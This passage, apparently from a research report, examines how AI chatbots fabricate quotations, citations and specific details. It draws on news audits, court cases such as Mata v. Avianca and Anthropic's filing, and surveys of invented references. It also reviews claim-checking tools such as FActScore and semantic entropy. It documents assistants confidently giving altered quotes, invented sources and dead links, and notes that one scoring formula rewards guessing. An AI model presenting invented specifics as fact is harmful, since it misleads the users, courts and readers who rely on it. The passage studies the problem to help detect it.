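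Under the toolkit, it is also a fault for an assistant to copy someone's words without quotation marks, as NPR found Perplexity doing. Such an answer presents real words as the assistant's own but invents nothing, which is another reason not to read the 12% as a rate of fabrication.

Invented details outside quotation marks are harder to count from these results. Asked about bird flu, ChatGPT stated that "regions like Shropshire and parts of Dorset" had prevention zones in which farmers had to keep poultry indoors. All of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors, and the BBC article it cited did not contain the claim. In an answer about Chinese exports, many of ChatGPT's numbers were in neither of its sources, and the Swiss broadcaster SRF found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were true. The EBU reports significant accuracy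 problems in 20% of answers, but this figure includes answers that were only out of date, such as those that named Francis as pope after his death.

### A quotation compared with its source

Two of the quotations in Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham refuse collectors' strike appear to be invented. A third, attributed to Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, comes from a BBC article that Perplexity cited. The EBU gives both Perplexity's version and the BBC's, so readers can compare them phrase by phrase.

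| Graham in the BBC article | Graham in Perplexity's answer |
|---|---|
| "The bottom line is that" | (left out) |
| "our members can't afford to have" | "Our members cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Perplexity's version has the correct sum of money in the right place. It replaces "savage" with the milder "drastic", though a union leader presumably chose the stronger word on purpose. The last phrase changes the meaning most, because compensation suggests a payment, while mitigation could include introducing the cuts more slowly or moving people to other jobs. Someone who repeated Perplexity's version could report that Graham had asked for money when she had asked for something broader.

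Perplexity's sentence follows the order of the original and replaces most of its words with near-synonyms. Without quotation marks, it would be a passable paraphrase. An exact-match check would reject both this sentence and the invented quotation from the city council.

The comparison can't show why the words changed. The model may have paraphrased the article and put quotation marks around the result, or it may have worked from a summary in which another part of the system had already changed the wording. The broadcasters saved each answer and the addresses of its sources, but not the text the assistant retrieved, so a link to the right article doesn't prove that the model was given Graham's sentence. The answer alone also doesn't show whether this was confabulation or strategic fabrication, or whether training on approval contributed.

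Journalists in the study told the EBU that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes. If raters of training data work at a similar speed, they will miss many invented details even when the source is available.

### Finding the source of a real quotation

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran the comparison in reverse, giving AI search tools real excerpts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They tested eight tools in February 2025 on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

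The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mostly because they declined less often. OpenAI's o4-mini showed the same pattern on SimpleQA.

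A wrong answer in this test may contain nothing invented. DeepSeek gave the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, but in many of those cases it may have named a real article. Dead links are better evidence of invention. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The Tow Center calls such links "fabricated or broken", since a publisher can move or delete a page. Grok often gave an invented address even when it had identified the article correctly, so a dead link doesn't mean that the rest of the answer is wrong.

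Dead links can also harm the publisher. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which took part in the EBU study, found that assistants invented addresses on its website. It worried that readers who clicked on these links might conclude that it had quietly removed a story on a polarizing subject.

The Tow Center acknowledges that few people use a search tool in this way. It ran each query once, and the same prompts would probably produce different answers if run again. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool could not always open the article. Lack of access would justify declining to answer, but not giving a wrong answer confidently.

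### Invented detail in tests from 2026

More recent tests supply examples but no rate for quotations. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about false claims shortly before and again after it published articles debunking them. It tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, some shared by several models. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

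Most of the errors concern images and videos, such as a fake photograph that a chatbot treated as real, but two involve quoted words. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that City of York Council had published statements about flag displays that some people saw as "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". Grok wrote that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Full Fact calls both claims false but doesn't say where the words came from. The models may have invented them or repeated a hoax.

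A false detail in a chatbot's answer can come from a source instead of being invented by the chatbot. One Gemini model, for example, repeated a made-up claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the fake news articles it came from.

ChatGPT's mistake about a video of a fire in Glasgow looks more like a fabricated specific. ChatGPT said that the clip matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024, and that the fire was in a residential building on "Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv". The outlet, date and street make it look as if ChatGPT had traced the clip, much as "34%" and Dr Marwick make it look as if the assistant in the bus example had read an evaluation.

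When asked whether Keir Starmer had banned Mamdani from the UK, Grok correctly answered no but supported the answer with a false quotation from Mamdani. A test that scored only the main answer would have missed the false quotation. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Two tests from 2026 had more favourable results, but a chatbot could do well on both and still misquote the people it cites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports on 30 questions based on propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge the false claims. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that asks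 chatbots the same questions every day. The models accurately answered many of the 22 questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Their recurring faults were giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a different gap, in which chatbots get facts right but fail on context and judgement. Comparing quotations with their sources would not reveal this fault either, as Gemini's use of the satirical radio segment shows.

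### Objections to the questions, the reviewers and the products tested

Google and OpenAI object that Full Fact didn't test what the public uses. Full Fact reached the models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers, because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online. Google says that Full Fact used outdated models and that when Google entered the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

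The point about outdated models applies to the York example, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation at the time, also made several of the listed errors, but none of those involved quoted words. Google's retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before Full Fact published its articles. Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when the articles were already online, and models in the trial had often given corrected answers once they could find those articles.

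OpenAI adds that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If ChatGPT couldn't open the Glasgow video, that would help explain why it got the city wrong, but it would also have had even less reason to name a street.

OpenAI did not address the findings of the earlier audits in its replies. According to DW, it told the BBC in February 2025 that it helped 300 million weekly users "discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". It sent the Tow Center almost the same sentence, with 400 million users. Microsoft told the Tow Center that it respects publishers' instructions about which pages its software may visit.

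The overall rate of problems the broadcasters found depended heavily on which questions they asked. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The EBU points out that the organizers did not pick questions to trip up the assistants, and questions that most of the broadcasters had covered may be easier than obscure ones.

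The conditions were also unusual. Few people begin a question by asking for a particular broadcaster's articles. The EBU suspects that this request led Gemini to write phrases such as "according to Radio France" without a link, and it may also have encouraged extra quotations. With the blocks lifted, the assistants could read articles they normally can't. These conditions could raise or lower the rate of faulty quotations, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary use, even for the assistants of mid-2025.

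Reviewers can disagree about which changes to a quotation are significant. One journalist might think replacing "savage" with "drastic" is trivial, while another might think it misrepresents the speaker. Project teams checked that there was clear evidence for every significant issue, but the EBU does not describe a similar check for errors in answers that had passed. The process was therefore better at removing false alarms than at finding altered quotations that a reviewer had missed. The EBU also does not report how often two journalists agreed on the same answer.

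The journalists worked for organizations with an interest in the outcome. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their articles, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names would stop a reviewer from favouring one company, but not from judging all four harshly. Such bias would matter more for ratings of context or tone than for quotations, because anyone with the article can check whether the quoted words are there.

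## Invented references and quotations in court filings, papers and books

Fabricated specifics appear in court filings, research papers and books, even though these pass through professionals whose work includes checking. By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had invented, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

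Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but professionals make the same mistake. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The invented case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the Guardian's report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

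AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes a California dispute in which a trial court's order relied on fake cases. The appeal court called such reliance an abuse of discretion, but ruled that the party appealing had forfeited the right to object.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed what they presented as copies. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they continued to stand by the fake decisions.

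### Real cases with invented quotations

Sylvia Noland sued her former employer in California, lost and appealed. Nearly all the quotations in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, as were many in the reply brief. Only a few of the cited cases did not exist, but many did not discuss the topics for which the lawyer cited them. *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025) reports that the appeals court fined the lawyer $10,000 in September 2025.

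According to Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025), the lawyer acknowledged that AI had generated the quotations but argued against a penalty, saying they had not known that AI can fabricate legal authority. The court replied that counsel plainly had not read the cases, according to TDCAA's (2025) summary of the ruling. A search for each case by name would have found most of them but would not have exposed any of the false quotations.

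In December 2025, the California Court of Appeal dealt with another brief containing many invented quotations from published decisions in *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025). In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Calvert (2026) cites this remark in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

### The citation in Anthropic's filing

In May 2025, a false citation turned up in a court filing for Anthropic. Music publishers had sued the company over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's exchanges with users Anthropic should hand over. In a sworn declaration, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen proposed a 25% margin of error, while the publishers wanted 5%. Under the standard sample-size formula, with the values both sides accepted, a 25% margin requires about 1 million exchanges and a 5% margin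 about 26 million.

A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, found a supporting article through Google. Ivana Dukanovic, another lawyer there, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025) describes the errors that followed, and *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the main citation as filed.

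| Detail | In the filing | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Article's title | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" (followed by a subtitle) |
| Article's authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Journal, year and link | *The American Statistician*, 2024, with a working link | The same |
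| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | The same, after the lawyers had corrected them |
| Title of a second source | "Sample Size Estimation" | "Computing Necessary Sample Size" |
| Author of a third source | "Lower Windward Environmental LLC" | "Windward Environmental LLC" |

Claude invented a title and attached the wrong authors to a real article. It could have taken the details it got right from the link, which contains the year and the journal's serial number but not the title or authors. This pattern is consistent with Claude never having opened the page, but Dukanovic doesn't say whether it could.

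The legal team clicked on the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. Chen also read the article before the filing and did not catch the error either. The publishers' lawyer then contacted one of the supposed authors, who called the cited article a "complete fabrication", according to Stereogum's *AI Company Anthropic Accused Of Citing Hallucinated Study*.

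In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the Northern District of California, Dukanovic called the error "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority". The judge called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but considered it less grave than it had first seemed, because the article exists and a person had found it. The judge also couldn't see how a manual check had missed a completely different title. The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the citation, counted the error against the credibility of the whole declaration, and set the margin of error at about 11.3%, which meant a sample of 5 million exchanges.

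The publishers also disputed whether the real article helped Anthropic. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) points out that the article recommends a range of 10% to 50%, whereas Anthropic had described 25% as "widely accepted". Because 25% falls within that range, it is defensible, but the article doesn't single it out as the standard.

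### A book about truth and a report about AI

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, contained 26 faulty quotations by his own account, despite five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that he used AI to help organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and that the acknowledgments disclosed this.

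Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of a quotation the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, a US defence research agency. Two days later, the newspaper ran the story on its front page. The reporter had also flagged a quotation attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum replaced it in a new edition and confirmed the new wording with her.

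Editors and proofreaders had challenged citations, and the process had removed dead links, false identifiers and quotations that lacked a source. The remaining errors read smoothly. Rosenbaum says that AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a genuine quotation checked early on could be wrong by publication, and only comparing it with the source after the last edit would catch the error.

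Rosenbaum accepts responsibility for the errors, but the same article presents an answer from ChatGPT as a clarification of OpenAI's position on truth, even though a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that made it.

In June 2026 a report on AI by the consultancy KPMG drew similar criticism. It was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026). The article also includes a warning from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, that citation hallucinations are rising. The word "hallucinations" can cover anything from a wrong page number to a nonexistent study, so this description alone doesn't show how much of the report was fabricated.

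### Why cases can't give a rate

All these cases became public because someone caught the error. The number on record is

recorded cases = affected documents × share that someone catches and reports

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that a court never mentioned. In an NPR interview in July 2025, when the total was 206, Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025).

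The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But if filings now contain fewer fake cases and more false quotations from real ones, courts may also be catching a smaller share of the affected filings. If they caught half of them in the first quarter and 40% in the third, for example, the true numbers would be 924 and 940, a slight rise.

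Charlotin now thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the rate at roughly one documented case for every 41,000 US court cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher. The 41,000 also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the ratio doesn't measure how risky it is for a lawyer to rely on a chatbot's research.

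### Counts in model-written literature reviews

Researchers can measure how often a model invents references by asking it for references and checking every one. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, two for each of three disorders. They searched several databases for each of the 176 references and also looked through the cited journal issue for the doubtful ones.

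One study found that of 176 references, 35 did not exist, 64 were real but had at least one wrong detail, and 77 were accurate. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had earlier checked 636 references in 84 short reviews written by two older models.

| Model | Year | Nonexistent, share of all references | Wrong details, share of real references | Either fault, share of all references |
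|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 55% | 43% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 20% | 45% | 56% |

GPT-4o appears worse than GPT-4, but the topics differed, and Linardon and colleagues counted any wrong detail as an error. More than a third of the real references that included a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) had the wrong one.

Summaries of the results have blurred the difference between fabricated references and real ones with errors. Linardon and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "nearly two-thirds" of the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but the true share is 99 of 176, or 56%. They may have added the 19.9% of all references that were fabricated to the 45.4% of real references that had errors. The headline of a news report in *Study* (Mallett, 2025) was that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time, which counts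 a real article with a wrong page number as fabricated. The report's summary also gives 141 as the number of references with errors, but that is the number of real references.

Fabrication varied by topic. Of the references on depression, 6% were fabricated, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less studied. There was only one review for each combination of disorder and review type, so a single unusual answer could change these figures considerably.

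A working link was weak evidence that a reference was accurate. Of the 33 nonexistent references with a DOI, 21 led to a real but unrelated article. Anthropic's filing gave the right link but the wrong title, so a checker has to compare the cited title with the article the link opens.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a larger audit, covered ten models and 69,557 references. It found no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for any, and concluded that asking for citations induces the fabrication. But those answers had no references to fabricate, and the test did not count invented figures or names in them.

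### Counts in published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they submit a paper, and reviewers can catch others. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) looked for those that remained in papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Software extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers and searched databases for their titles, focusing on references to two large collections of papers. It flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match.

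When Sakai and colleagues checked these papers by hand, they confirmed an invented reference in 295, so nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The researchers stopped checking a paper after finding one invented reference, so they did not count the total number of invented references. They call their count of affected papers a lower bound.

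At least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 contained fabricated references, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Some papers under review for ICLR 2026 contained fabrications but had received reviewer scores of 8 out of 10. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, a conference in that field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

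An invented reference doesn't prove that the author got it from a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy one from a search engine or reference manager. They also count a reference as invented if a similar work exists but at least two main details, such as the title and authors, are wrong, so some of their cases may be garbled references to real papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoid judging references one by one. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large archives and measured how the share without a match had changed since before ChatGPT:

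invented references ≈ all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

The subtraction removes ordinary typing errors and database gaps, as long as these stayed about as common as before. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references ranged from 0.21% at bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% at SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

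These shares are far below the 20% that Linardon and colleagues found in GPT-4o's reviews. Authors don't take all their references from chatbots, and some remove the invented ones. The estimate also covers only nonexistent titles. It leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain, a problem Zhao and colleagues consider more common.

Professional review stopped only a minority of the invented references. Moderators at arXiv, an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, don't systematically check references. They rejected papers with invented references disproportionately often, but an estimated 78.8% of the inventions still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology papers that had unmatched references on bioRxiv and later appeared in journals. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

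Checking may also become less reliable as invented references spread. Google Scholar lists some nonexistent works because other papers cite them, so a reviewer who searches for an invented title can find an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if several papers cited it, so their method would miss an invented reference that authors had copied from one another.

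## Automatic detection of fabricated claims in long answers

A program can check a reference by searching for its title, but most fabricated specifics appear in ordinary sentences alongside true details. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Software therefore usually separates the claims before checking them.

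### Checking one claim at a time

The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the trial" with "the council's six-month trial of a cheaper bus fare".
3. Search the web or a set of documents for evidence about the claim.
4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

A language model typically does everything except the search. Applied to the opening bus example, with the council's report as the only source, the method should give these labels:

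| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cheaper fare raised ridership by 34% | Not found | The report gives no figure and names no cause |
| Helena Marwick is a transport economist | Not found | The report doesn't mention her |
| Marwick evaluated the fare trial | Not found | The same |
| Marwick called the effect "unusually clear" | Not found | The same |
| The report attributes the rise to the fare | Contradicted | The report says "cannot" |

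Min and colleagues developed this approach for biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. An answer's FActScore is the share of its atomic claims that the source supports. When freelancers checked biographies of 183 people by hand, the average score was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web.

In Perplexity's answers, the presence of a citation was almost useless for judging a sentence's accuracy. Citations appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.96.

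In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and adds the rewriting step and a check that each claim is relevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE extracts claims not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and splits one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

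### "Not found" does not mean "invented"

Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from AI answers with the top Google results for each. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted nine (2.8%). The other 135 (42%) were inconclusive, nearly always because the results left part of the claim unconfirmed.

VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, which would include 45% of this sample. If the search results were accurate, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found nothing for or against it.

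Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven failed because a page that should have mentioned the fact did not. One of these was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The human checkers had wrongly marked three others as unsupported. In one of these, the evidence that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* was on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

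The same problem affects studies that use such software to count errors before and after training, as Chen and colleagues did. Some of the claims they count as false may be true claims that the search failed to confirm.

### Scoring a whole answer

Under FActScore, an answer with one safe fact gets 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore introduced F1@K, which also takes into account how much the answer covers. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of claims checked and K the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage, then

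precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Suppose an answer has 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its score is about 0.70. An answer with 30 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.64.

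The score can therefore reward guessing. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being supported, p, is greater than S / (N + K), which is half the current score. At a score of 0.70, a model raises its expected score by adding any detail with more than a 35% chance of being supported, even one that is probably false. Right-or-wrong grading creates a similar incentive to guess on short questions.

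The choice of K also affects the score. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for requests for detailed factual answers.

Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims in the answers being compared. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of F1@K that also counts unsupported claims towards recall. F1@K scores are comparable only if they use the same K and the same recall rule.

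### Cost and accuracy of newer systems

Checking every claim separately is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 to check each biography. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with commercial models, about $2.60 per answer, and then trained open models to do the work more cheaply. SAFE can take 13 model and search calls to check a single claim.

Rajendhran and colleagues estimate that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls to check an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. They trained a small model to extract and label all the claims at once, which made the process 6.6 times as fast. The correlation between its scores and VeriScore's was 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models. But it reproduced only 66% of VeriScore's extracted claims with the same label. Such a tool is better suited to ranking models than to identifying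 which sentence in an answer is wrong.

Min and colleagues found a similar difference between overall and individual accuracy. For each of the three models, at least one automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score, but no version did so for all three. The version that came closest for InstructGPT and ChatGPT did so partly because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and its score for Perplexity was 9.9 points too low. A version that used ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but it tended to accept unsupported ones and so overestimated the overall score.

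*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of these systems. The paper's own system groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and keeps short notes so it can reuse the evidence. FIRE, a 2025 system, keeps searching until it can reach a verdict on a claim. The table shows accuracy on 6,954 human-labelled claims. The search counts are averages over the answers in that test and a second one. *Macro-F1* averages accuracy scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a system can't do well just by accepting everything.

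| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted as supported | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

EAVer has the best results with the fewest searches, but it still accepts more than a third of unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 on its own has a higher macro-F1 than all the older search systems, even though most of them accept fewer unsupported claims than it does. That suggests the older systems reject more true claims.

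The comparison also depends on how each system splits an answer into claims. Zheng and colleagues scored a system's label for a claim only when the claim's wording was close to that of one in the answer key. FActScore and FIRE often split answers differently from the key, so their results may be based on an unrepresentative set of claims.

### Agreement with human checkers

People can agree well when they all have the same evidence. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators gave identical labels to 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. They were agreeing about what the search results showed, and those results could still be wrong or incomplete.

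People and software agree less on specialist topics. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports that VeriScore matched human judgments of scientific claims 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.27, which implies that chance would have produced about 58% agreement. These figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results.

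Expert labels aren't always reliable either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*DeepFact*, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid test claims with known answers, including some with invented references or reversed causes. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims were unsupported, so an expert who rejected every test claim would have scored about 80%, assuming any rejection counted as correct.

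The experts did much better at settling disputes. When an AI agent disagreed with an existing label, it had to submit evidence, and an expert decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims had risen to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues used this process to build a benchmark, on which their checking agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. This agent reads whole documents rather than search excerpts, which probably helps with research claims. However, AI agents also helped revise the benchmark's labels, which could favour agents that work similarly.

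*HalluHard* (2026) also uses a checker that reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. The benchmark has 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking had hallucination rates of about 30% even with web search, and Opus 4.5's rate was about 60% without it.

### Mechanisms, obscure names and false evidence

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the part that is wrong. In the bus example, a program might split "the cheaper fare raised ridership" into "the council introduced a cheaper fare" and "ridership rose". The council's report supports both claims, but not the causal link between them. Song and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that a championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence of the win and of the reputation doesn't show that the win strengthened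 the reputation.

If the sentence is left whole, however, a search may find nothing that addresses the connection, and the claim is then labeled "not found" whether the mechanism is real or invented. Someone may need to read several documents and reason about them to tell which.

Obscure names are difficult because models make more mistakes about them and there is less evidence to check claims against. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest.

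An unusual name can also make a claim easier to check when evidence exists. Zheng and colleagues' system was right about 80.4% of the claims it marked as low confidence, 67.3% of those it marked medium and 85.1% of those it marked high. They suggest that niche names and technical terms lead to precise searches. But a search about Einstein's Nobel Prize returns many pages that mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, the year he received it, so a checker can easily confuse the two.

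Checkers can also accept a fabricated claim because their evidence is false. FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and even Wikipedia can contradict itself. For example, its text said the producer Sajid Nadiadwala had won "various" debut director awards for a film, while a table listed one. Huang and colleagues warn that a source cited in a research report may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

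The web contains fabricated evidence too, such as the fake news articles about King Charles and Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers. A checker that retrieved these pages could label an invented claim as supported.

### Comparing repeated answers

Some methods need no outside evidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies:

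1. Generate, say, ten answers to the question.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "ridership rose 34%" and "a 34% rise in ridership" form one group.
3. Calculate the *semantic entropy*, which is higher when the answers spread across more groups.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

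If all ten answers give 34%, the entropy is 0. If five give 34%, three give 12% and two report no effect, it is 1.03. If all ten differ, it reaches its maximum of 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics. They measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across six models from 2023. Entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.691, because it also rises when only the phrasing changes.

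For long answers, one detection method extracts each claim and writes questions that the claim would answer. The model answers each question three more times, and the method compares those answers with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in precision. In one example, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

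Another drawback is that generating several answers to every question takes more compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a way to estimate the entropy from the model's internal state, which is somewhat less accurate than methods that use about ten times as much compute.

### Inventions that stay the same

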